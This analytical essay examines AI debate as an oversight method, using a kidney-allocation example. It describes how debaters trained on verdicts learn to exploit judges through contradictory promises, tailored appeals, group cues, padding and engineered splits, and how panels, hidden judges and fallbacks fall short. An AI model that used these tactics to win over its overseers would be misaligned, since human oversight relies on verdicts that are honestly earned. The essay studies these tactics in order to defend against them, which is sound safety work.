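The opponent can object to how a debater breaks down the dispute. Researchers at OpenAI saw the need for such objections when they ran debates about physics problems with human debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters often succeeded by "breaking down the problem in the wrong way" and then making claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the dishonest debater's breakdown. The researchers changed the rules so that both sides presented their own arguments at the same time, and either could object to the other's particular claims or to the overall structure of the argument.

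Such an objection works when the split is faulty by the judge's own standards. If the debater for A says that the hospital may pass over B as long as A would benefit more, the opponent can reply that a promise to B would matter too. A judge who cares about promises should then reject the split. But all three judges in the example accept that P and Q are the right conditions, so the opponent can't point to a flaw in the split. It can only object to the procedure, because different judges will answer the two parts.

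Barnes and colleagues also found that dishonest debaters shifted the meaning of their words depending on which part of their argument the opponent challenged. In the kidney debate, "passing over B is fair" could mean that it breaks no rule, while "the hospital may do whatever is fair" needs a much stronger sense of "fair". The researchers addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part the questioner will challenge later, so it can't tailor its definition to that challenge. This should work as well for moral words as for physical ones, but it doesn't help with P and Q, whose meanings can stay fixed throughout.

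The opponent could instead ask that one judge decide the whole question, which would cut A's chance to 33%. This is practical if the rules allow it and the question is small enough for one person, as the kidney case is. It wouldn't work for a plan with thousands of steps, which can be judged only in parts.

Voting directly on the whole question has a drawback even in small cases. If the judges refuse to let the hospital pass over B, the hospital can't give B's rival a reason that most of them accept, because most think the benefit is large enough and most think there was no promise. This favors voting on the conditions and accepting what follows. But List and Pettit point out that no particular propositions are the natural premises. Judge 2 might be surer that passing over B is wrong than of any view about promises, and might work backwards from that to a view about promises. A debate about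 how to split the question can therefore divide the judges just as the original question did.

Li and colleagues' rule against fragile arguments helps with the most extreme splits. When an argument needs all of n conditions to hold, an error about any one of them overturns it, so its sensitivity is n. A protocol with a limit of 4 would reject the case with ten conditions but allow the ones with two or three. It would also reject an honest argument for an act that really must meet ten conditions.

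A more promising remedy is to keep the same judge for every part. If one judge rules on both P and Q, A's side wins only when that judge is Judge 1, which again is 33% of the time. In a debate that follows a single path, however, the opponent has to contest the right condition, which is the promise in front of Judge 2 and the benefit in front of Judge 3. If it can't tell these judges apart and has to guess, A's side still wins 67% of the time. Hiding the judge's identity would then protect the debater that chose the split, because the opponent would need to know the judge to prevent a verdict that the judge would reject.

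## When adapting to a judge is fair and when it is exploitation

When a question has a known answer, exploitation is fairly easy to define. A debater exploits the judge when it wins with the wrong answer because of a weakness in the judge. Kenton and colleagues could detect this by checking verdicts against an answer key. This definition misses a debater that uses padding to win with the right answer, but a developer who counts wrong verdicts will usually notice a problem.

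The kidney debate has no wrong verdicts to count, because the two judges share no standard by which either is wrong. A developer also can't assume that one of them reasoned badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, nearly all philosophers who want political decisions to rest on reasons all citizens can accept also assume that some deep disagreement comes from the normal working of human reason, not just from prejudice or self-interest.

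Measuring how far a speech moves the verdicts doesn't distinguish exploitation from fair persuasion either, because a good reason moves verdicts too. A definition of exploitation for value disputes therefore has to depend on how the debater won.

Philosophers discuss this problem as manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) contrasts with both coercion and rational persuasion. They haven't agreed on a definition. Many accounts require an intention to mislead, which makes them hard to apply to a trained debater, because reinforcement learning keeps whatever wins, whether or not anything in the system intends it. Michael Klenk instead treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether its method reveals any reasons. A debater rewarded only for verdicts fits that description well, whether or not its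 argument is excellent. Klenk's account is therefore more useful for criticizing the training than for telling fair speeches from unfair ones.

Four other tests avoid the question of intention by looking at the appeal itself.

### If the judge saw why the debater chose the appeal

On the first test, an appeal exploits the judge if it would stop working once the judge saw why the debater chose it. Suppose a debater tells a judge that most Democrats in Congress take B's side, and the judge learns that the debater says this only to Democrats. The judge may well decide that the remark had nothing to do with who should get the kidney. Learning why the debater mentioned A's rare tissue type should matter much less, since A would still be unlikely to match another kidney.

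The test resembles an influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) likewise contrasts covertly pursuing an undisclosed objective with openly arguing for a position. In a debate, the judge knows that both sides want to win, but doesn't know why a debater chose one argument over another.

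However, some unfair appeals, such as nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, work even though people usually notice them. The line "You would be making B wait a seventh year" could make a judge feel guilty even if the judge knew the debater had chosen it for that purpose. Disclosure has also had mixed results in experiments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI models with a persuasive goal steered a majority of shoppers' choices towards sponsored products, and standard transparency measures did little to prevent it.

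Good arguments can also fail the test. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot, which used facts and evidence to argue for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 among those who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would defend and an order to conceal its goal.

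If the chatbot's facts were true and relevant, the test would wrongly count about half of their effect as exploitation. If some were false or one-sided, people were right to be more careful. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. But people who saw the instructions argued back more without becoming noticeably angrier, so they don't seem to have rejected the message out of resentment. Debate judges already know that the debaters are trying to persuade them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that disclosure adds little when the intent is obvious. They didn't test a more specific disclosure, such as telling a judge "the debater chose this argument because of your past verdicts".

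### Telling another judge something incompatible

Under the second test, a debater exploits its judges if it makes incompatible claims to them while defending the same side. For example, it might tell one judge that waiting time is irrelevant and another that nothing matters more. The test has a big practical advantage because a developer can apply it by comparing transcripts, without knowing what any judge was thinking.

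The words "the same side" are necessary because the same model may argue for A in one debate and for B in the next. In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman distinguishes expressive sincerity (roughly, saying what you believe) from discursive integrity (roughly, standing by what you say) and argues that political debate needs attention to both. A debater with an assigned side can't always say what it believes, if it believes anything, but it can still stand by what it says.

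A debater can pass this test and still exploit every judge in the same way, since it could give them all the same padding and jargon without contradicting itself.

The test's result can also depend on a few words. A debater who tells one judge that "extra years of life don't matter" contradicts what it tells a judge who cares about them, but it can avoid the contradiction by saying "If, as you believe, extra years of life don't matter, B should get the kidney." A debater could pass the test by adding "as you believe" to every argument. Whether that would be an evasion or an improvement depends on whether it is fair to argue from premises one doesn't hold.

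### Going around the judge's reasoning

An appeal fails a third test if it changes the verdict without giving the judge anything to reason about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as using honest, rational arguments that lead people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Winning by length fails this test because the length of a speech has no bearing on which patient should get the kidney.

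Framing is a harder case. Patients are more likely to agree to an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than if the surgeon says that 10% die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation disputes some people's argument that choosing the more effective version isn't manipulative because the surgeon has to say it somehow. It gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. A debater likewise has to put some fact first, but this doesn't justify choosing the order for its effect on a biased judge.

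The test is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as going around someone's reasoning. If only appeals that avoid reasoning altogether count, the test rules out little besides subliminal messages and allows guilt trips. But if any non-rational influence counts, it rules out much ordinary moral argument. For example, the debater for B might ask the judge to imagine a seventh year on dialysis, which adds no new fact but may help the judge understand what a year of waiting is like. Treating appropriate emotions as part of good reasoning could allow such appeals, but someone would then have to decide which emotions are appropriate, and the two kidney judges may disagree about that too.

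Claudia Mills offers a more precise version, in which a manipulator disguises bad reasons as good ones and treats reasons as "causal levers" rather than justifications. If "bad" means actually bad, the test again lacks an answer key, because the judges disagree about which reasons are good. If it means bad in the debater's opinion, the test requires a debater with opinions of its own and may rule out too much. Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for democratic persuasion, for instance, prohibit appeals to reasons that the persuader doesn't accept, so an atheist could never tell a Christian that Christianity requires generosity to refugees.

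### What the judge would think on reflection

The last test counts a verdict as exploited if the judge wouldn't endorse it after reaching reflective equilibrium. This test is attractive because it needs no standard beyond the judge's own. For example, asking a judge to imagine life on dialysis is fair if the judge would still give that thought weight on reflection.

Suppose, though, that the debater for B wins using only a party cue, and the judge would have chosen B anyway after years of reflection. The debater still gave the judge no reason to choose B. Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation covers this case because it includes getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. A better test is whether the judge would still accept both the verdict and the consideration that moved them.

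The original version also classes some honest debaters as exploiters. If the judge would settle on A after reflection, the debater for B counts as exploiting the judge whenever it wins, even if it made the best honest case available and its opponent argued badly. This is the old definition, winning with the wrong answer, except that the right answer now depends on the judge and nobody can check it. Asking about the consideration instead of the verdict avoids some of this unfairness, but it still requires a guess about what the judge would think.

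### The case for adapting to an audience

All four tests treat adaptation as suspicious. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca defended it as part of arguing in *The New Rhetoric*, first published in French in 1958. They held that an argument aims to win the agreement of the people it addresses, so it has to start from something they accept. If a judge gives no weight to how long each patient has already lived, a speech about A's youth gives that judge no reason to choose A. The debater has to switch to the seven extra years to argue with this judge at all, so the switch isn't a trick.

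Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca thought some successful arguments were better than others. They called an argument persuasive if it claims to be valid only for a particular audience, and convincing if it claims the agreement of every rational being, whom they called the universal audience. Each speaker has to imagine what this audience would accept, because it isn't a sample of real people. The agreement of such an audience is "a matter, not of fact, but of right", in a passage quoted in *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002).

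An argument is convincing in this sense if the debater could offer it to any reasonable person as a good one. A common-ground argument doesn't necessarily meet that test. In the kidney model, argument Z, about A's rare tissue type, did equally well with both types of judge, but padding might do so too.

*Rhetoric versus philosophy* (2009) concludes that Perelman's imagined "universal audience" generally fails in the role he gives it. Notes on the book from McMaster University include the objection that even this audience can accept bad arguments, because the speaker may be mistaken about what is reasonable. This is a serious problem for AI debate because a trained debater would learn what seems reasonable partly from the verdicts of judges who like padding.

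Tindale (2006), in *Perelman, Informal Logic and the Historicity of Reason*, rejects the idea that a focus on audiences permits speakers to exploit them. On his reading of Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's book, arguing with people means treating them as worth persuading and taking an interest in their state of mind. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca add that speakers can nearly always give up on an audience they could win over only by methods they find repugnant. A debater rewarded for every win has no incentive to give up, so this defence works much better for a speaker with scruples than for one trained only to win.

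John Rawls sets stricter conditions. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he describes "reasoning from conjecture", in which speakers argue from what they believe to be other people's basic religious or secular doctrines. For example, a speaker who doesn't believe in God might suggest to a believer that religious toleration is a limit God sets on human liberty. Rawls requires such reasoning to be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must explain their intentions openly, say that they don't themselves assert the premises, and aim to clear up a misunderstanding.

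Rawls therefore permits what Dowding prohibits, as long as the speaker is open about it. But he wanted to show people that their own doctrines allow them to support a reasonable form of democracy, which is a narrower purpose than winning a debate about a kidney. A judge can check whether a debater has disclaimed its premises, but not whether it is trying to clear up a misunderstanding, and a debater trained on verdicts probably isn't.

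*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman, 2012) defends the practice against the objections that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret a doctrine. The last objection applies especially to an AI debater, which could state a faith's teaching fluently but get it wrong. An opponent who knew the faith better could correct the error, but would have a reason to do so only if the correct teaching helped its own side.

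### Sorting four cases

Here is how the tests apply to four appeals in the kidney debate.

- **A religious reason.** The judge believes that God values every life equally, however many years it has left. The debater for B doesn't share this belief but argues from it.
- **Selected reasons.** The debater for A tells one judge about the seven extra years and another about A's youth. Both points are true.
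- **Contradictory promises.** The debater for A tells one judge that a verdict for A will be a single exception, and another that it will set the rule for all later patients.
- **A group cue.** The debater for B tells a judge only that the judge's party supports B's side.

| Appeal | Works if the judge sees why the debater chose it | Fits what other judges hear | Gives the judge something to reason about | Survives reflection |
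|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious reason | Yes, if openly conditional | Yes, if openly conditional | Yes | If the belief does |
| Selected reasons | Probably | Yes | Yes | Depends on what is missing |
| Contradictory promises | No | No | Yes | Not for both judges |
| Group cue | Often not | Yes, if true | No | The verdict might, but probably not the cue |

Giving a religious judge a religious reason seems fair when the debater says "on your view" and admits that it doesn't hold that view itself. If the debater pretends to share the faith, it uses the judge's trust in a fellow believer as well as the judge's premises, and it may have to contradict itself in front of an atheist judge.

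The contradictory promises are the clearest case of exploitation, yet they pass the third test. Each judge can reason perfectly well from the promise they heard, and the fault lies in the promises themselves. If one promise turns out to be true, the judge who heard it might even keep the same verdict after reflection. But that judge heard the true promise only by luck, since the debater would have told someone else the opposite.

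The second and third tests give opposite results for the group cue. A debater can truthfully cite Democrats to Democratic judges and a Republican senator to Republican judges without contradicting itself, while giving neither group any reason that concerns the patients. The first test is less reliable here than it looks. Cohen's participants mostly denied that their party had influenced them, so a judge who is told why the debater chose the cue might say that it made no difference and still follow it. A developer would have to compare verdicts with and without the disclosure.

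Selected reasons are the hardest to classify. They mostly pass the first three tests, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation raises the worry that even accurate information can be manipulative because of how it was selected. An opponent can make up for most omissions, but not when neither side wants to raise a fact, such as A's ability to work. If that fact would have changed the judge's verdict on reflection, the debate has failed the judge, even though both debaters behaved as good advocates should.

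These disagreements may be unavoidable. Some philosophers think manipulation has no defining feature, only a cluster of typical ones such as deception, pressure and playing on weaknesses. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. A developer can therefore object to the promises because they involve a falsehood, and to the group cue because it gives no reason, without defining exploitation in general.

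A debater can also treat each judge fairly and still leave the decision without a public justification. Rawls writes that giving separate justifications to particular people and groups until everyone is covered isn't public justification, because citizens need a basis they can share. In the kidney model, a debater that gave each type of judge the true argument that type liked best persuaded 80% of the judges, although none of its arguments alone would have persuaded more than 60%. If patient B asked why the kidney went to A, the hospital could give a reason that persuaded some of the judges, but it couldn't honestly say that this reason had persuaded 80% of them.

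## Ways to limit exploitation and what they cost

A developer can reduce what debaters gain from exploiting judges without first settling what counts as exploitation. But a remedy for one kind of variation among judges may do nothing about another. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased judgement and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Most remedies for debate are better suited to biased judgement than to contested values.

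### Hiding the judge

The simplest measure is to draw a new judge at random for each debate and keep debaters from learning who it is. This limits their ability to exploit differences between judges. A debater that doesn't know which type of judge it has can't choose the argument that type favours, which in the kidney model would cut its chance of winning from 80% to 60%. The measure doesn't help with biases that all judges share, such as a preference for long speeches, because a debater can exploit those without knowing who is judging.

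The debater can also still learn about the pool. In a comment in *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a former winner of the world's biggest debating tournament compares judge bias in debate training to trends in competitive debating, where people end up using buzzwords. The analogy rests on experience, not measurement, but competitive debaters get much less practice than a model trained on thousands of verdicts.

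Hiding a judge's name may not be enough if the judge can speak. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge took a turn in every round, and a judge who keeps asking about waiting time shows the debaters that it matters to them. A developer could prevent this by showing judges only finished transcripts, but honest debaters also need to know what the judge is thinking. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In their next debate, they let one judge ask questions throughout and then showed the transcript to other judges. This could help here too, because the questions would reveal the concerns of someone whose verdict doesn't count.

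Choosing judges at random also makes it slower to learn which arguments are better. A developer would need about 1,500 debates with each argument to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 55%.

There is little direct evidence on how much hiding the judge's profile from debaters helps, because Rahman and colleagues gave it either to both debaters or to neither.

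### Letting the opponent object

Another option is to let each debater tell the judge why the other chose its argument. Irving and Askell treat pointing out a judge's biases as a normal move in debate, and they suggest an experiment to test whether it works. It would build on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and found that otherwise identical applicants got different response rates depending on whether their names sounded white or African American. The experiment would add a few steps of debate to the hiring decision. An argument against a candidate based on the name might look so obviously racist that some judges would turn against it.

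This experiment doesn't require knowing whom the employer should hire, only that the name shouldn't affect the answer. The same is true of party cues in the kidney debate. Judges who disagree about how much waiting time should count may still agree that a party's name shouldn't decide who gets the kidney, so the opponent can appeal to that shared standard.

Opponents will find it harder to object when the debater has tailored its argument to the judge's values. If the opponent says "You are hearing about A's youth because you care about fairness", the judge can reasonably answer that fairness matters. The objection might also make judges discount good arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people a chatbot's instructions halved the effect of its arguments, possibly including the good ones. If judges react the same way, debaters will learn to accuse each other of tailoring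 in every debate, because answering a one-sentence accusation takes several sentences.

A developer could require evidence for the accusation. For example, the opponent could question a copy of the debater that was given a different description of the judge, and then show the real judge both answers. This would expose a debater that makes incompatible claims to different judges, but it would do little against one that gives each judge a different true reason. Barnes and colleagues used similar cross-examination to catch shifting definitions, so it is unclear how well it would work against tailoring.

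The best evidence on the value of a reply comes from Kenton and colleagues' maths problems, where letting the solver answer the critic made up for much of the damage from weakening the judge. But the weakened judge's verdicts still became less reliable during training, about as fast as the normal judge's did without a reply, so the reply didn't stop the debaters from learning to exploit the judge. A reply would probably help less in a value dispute, since there may be no mistake to point out.

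### Using several judges

Panels are the usual remedy for noise. The mathematical case for them is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) explain in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* for a yes-or-no question with a true answer. If each judge has an independent chance above 50% of being right, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows, but it approaches zero if each judge's chance is below 50%. With nine judges, the majority is right 73% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 27% if each is right 40% of the time.

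When some judges are better than others, the most accurate rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that judge's chance of being right. In an example from Abramowitz and colleagues, three experts are right 60% of the time, a fourth 70% and a fifth 90%. The fifth expert's weight exceeds the other four weights combined, so the panel always follows that expert and is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under a simple majority. In practice nobody knows p exactly, so researchers often use judges' stated confidence instead.

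Carro and colleagues also tested panels in their 2026 experiments with 507 people. They formed 72 groups of three from existing judges who had read the same debate and worked out how each group would have voted.

| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Majority of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

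Confidence-weighted voting did best, but it was right in only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority vote. Most of the improvement came from the debate itself. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. Taking a simple majority added roughly 4 percentage points, and weighting votes by confidence added about 3 more.

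The groups' accuracy also depended heavily on what their members already believed. The weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time when most members began with the right general belief about the topic, but only 44.4% of the time when most began with the wrong one.

Discussion didn't make judges more accurate. In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Consultancy also raised confidence, from 57 to 73, without improving accuracy. These results are a reason for caution about weighting votes by confidence, even though the most confident judges in the debate experiments were right more often than the rest.

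AI panels did worse than human ones. Carro and colleagues gave each AI judge a right or wrong belief about the topic, so that half the panels had a mistaken majority. Judges tended to conform when everyone on their panel was a copy of the same model. On three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these figures were 54% and 5%. Judges in the minority were more likely to give in when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%).

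On panels that mixed different models and personas, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were wrong. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, though the experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't significantly improve final accuracy under any of the rules tested.

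In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues credit them with predicting that larger panels wouldn't help if the judges share a bias. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also stress the worst case, in which a debater steers towards the claims that judges are most likely to get wrong. Carro and colleagues didn't test that case. Their debaters argued for assigned statements, weren't trained on the verdicts and didn't know what the judges believed.

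Carro and colleagues also used only factual claims. They left out subjective questions because a change of opinion on one wouldn't show that the judge's opinion had improved. Their results are therefore good evidence that small groups can correct some factual mistakes, but they don't show how a panel should handle a value dispute.

### Why a panel can't correct a difference in values

If differences in values lead 60% of a pool of judges to favour patient A, a random panel of nine will choose A 73% of the time, as in the factual example. In that example, the other judges corrected individual mistakes, but here they outvote the judges who care more about waiting. Adding judges only makes it more certain that the larger side of the pool will win.

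A larger panel is also easier to predict. If a debater can choose its side and knows only that 60% of the pool favours A, it can argue for A and win 60% of the time before one random judge, but about 98% of the time before 101 judges who decide by majority vote. A larger panel reduces the benefit of profiling individual judges but increases the benefit of siding with the pool's majority.

Weighting votes in proportion to judges' stated confidence gives the debater another option. One judge with a confidence of 90 outweighs two at 40, so a debater can win by making its supporters more certain and ignoring everyone else.

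A diverse panel would represent more values, but someone has to decide how many judges of each kind to include. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan distinguishes two ways of capturing a court or committee: forcing its members to agree, and packing it with members who will deliver the desired verdict. Dewan's defence against forced agreement is to treat consensus as a warning sign and refuse to convict on it. AI panels can also reach consensus through conformity, without anyone intending it, which is a good reason to record the votes before any discussion.

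A packed panel needs a different defence, because its majority can control the outcome even when dissent is recorded. The developer of a debate system could accidentally pack a panel by recruiting judges from one country or profession. Irving's proposal in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* doesn't solve this, because it protects against errors on a small share of questions, not against a pool of judges that leans one way on the question at hand.

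### What a single verdict hides

If a developer records only the winner, a panel that splits 53 to 47 looks the same as a unanimous one. AI judges can also leave disagreement out of their verdicts even when they are free to report it. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political controversies. One dilemma is whether doctors should carry out a procedure that would paralyse one patient but save four others from paralysis.

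The researchers tested five models, all now old, on answering questions directly, judging pairs of written answers and judging debates. In each role, the models could stay neutral or declare a tie. The table shows how often they did so on 43 moral dilemmas where at most 70% of people had given the same answer.

| Model | Answering directly | Judging two answers | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
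| GPT-4o | 84% | 39% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 1% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 3% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 14% | 19% |

All five models took sides more often as judges than when they answered for themselves. They may still have regarded the questions as open, because a judge can think that a question has no settled answer and still think that one side argued it better. Either way, the developer would see a winner and reward that side, even though people are divided. Radharapu and colleagues report that the judges often used utilitarian reasoning in moral dilemmas, such as preferring to save more lives. A judge like that would probably favour patient A, and debaters trained on its verdicts would learn to argue accordingly.

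The paper also concludes that AI judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. Other evidence suggests they are easier to persuade. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports a test of 20 AI systems as legal judges, in which the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average and 90% in the most extreme contests. Both results can be true because Radharapu and colleagues based their conclusion on how often each judge declared a tie, and that rate could stay the same even if a better debater changed who won the other debates.

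### Reporting how the judges divide

A developer can report how the judges split, for example that 53 of 100 chose A and 47 chose B. This makes differences in values visible instead of treating the minority as mistaken. Asking some judges twice can also show how much of the split is stable. Reporting the split doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

Judges can give probabilities instead of simply naming a winner, as they did at the end of each debate in Michael and colleagues' experiment. The experiment scored those probabilities against the correct answer and deducted 0.05 for each round, which gave judges a reason to report their beliefs honestly and to stop once another round wasn't worth the time. Nobody can score a judge's view of the kidney case this way, but a developer can check whether a second sample of judges from the same pool divides similarly.

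The main drawback of rewarding each debater by their share of the votes is a weaker training signal. A 53 to 47 split produces rewards of 0.53 and 0.47, a difference of 0.06, whereas the difference is 1 if the winner takes everything. Chance also matters more, because the share of votes in a random sample of 100 judges typically varies by about 5 percentage points. The model will therefore learn only slowly to prefer the majority's answer. That may be appropriate when people are so evenly divided, but it won't satisfy a developer who needs a system that makes decisions. Rewarding vote share also requires 100 verdicts instead of one.

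Reporting a division among judges can also reward debaters for creating one, if a close division has consequences of its own. Suppose the developer declares a draw whenever the smaller side has at least 40 of 100 judges, and gives each debater half a point. A debater with 35 judges gets nothing. Persuading five more earns it half a point, but persuading another 20 after that earns nothing extra. A debater that expects to lose should therefore try to divide the judges, which it could do by confusing some of them or by raising a side issue that splits the other side's supporters. This incentive doesn't arise if each debater simply wants as many votes as possible.

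Asking the same judges again would reveal disagreement caused by confusion, but not disagreement caused by a side issue that divided them permanently. A developer could look for the second kind by comparing how divided the judges were before and after the debate. But an increase in disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the debate went wrong, because the debate may have raised a consideration that most of the judges had overlooked.

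### Declining to act

Irving and Askell suggest that when people disagree about a question, an AI system could choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or leave the question for further human deliberation. They admit that this isn't always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right immediately. But they think a safe fallback usually exists for the decisions that matter most to long-term safety, because people can delay a potentially catastrophic decision and gather more information. Doing nothing may not be the best choice, but it leaves people where they would have been without a powerful AI system.

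This is persuasive when waiting does little harm. A system considering whether to rewrite a hospital's rules for allocating kidneys can leave the present rules in place while people argue about them. But once a donated kidney is available, the hospital is more like the driver, because the kidney will soon be useless. If the system declines to choose, the kidney is either wasted or allocated under the existing rules.

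Falling back on the existing rule when judges disagree favours one side. If the hospital normally gives kidneys to whoever has waited longest, and that is B, declining to act gives B the kidney. The debater for B then only needs to show that people disagree. If 40 dissenting judges out of 100 are enough to trigger the fallback, B can get the kidney even though 60 judges chose A.

The system also has to recognise that a question is disputed. The AI judges tested by Radharapu and colleagues would often have failed to do this, since most rarely declared a tie on moral dilemmas that divided people. A varied sample of human judges would be a better test, but a developer would still have to decide how much disagreement makes a question disputed. If one dissenter is enough, a judge who would refuse a patient because of race could block the decision. Radharapu and colleagues also point out that some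 disputed questions need a definite answer. Laws on alcohol differ between countries, for instance, and a developer may want a model to follow local law.

Irving and Askell mention research that could help set the limit. Graham and colleagues argue that different political views come from giving different weights to the same basic moral considerations, and Irving and Askell think similar analysis could predict which disagreements would survive full reflection. A developer could then use the fallback only for those disagreements and keep debating the ones that better information might resolve. But they present this as a question for social scientists to investigate, and any such prediction would be hard to check because nobody has reached full reflection.
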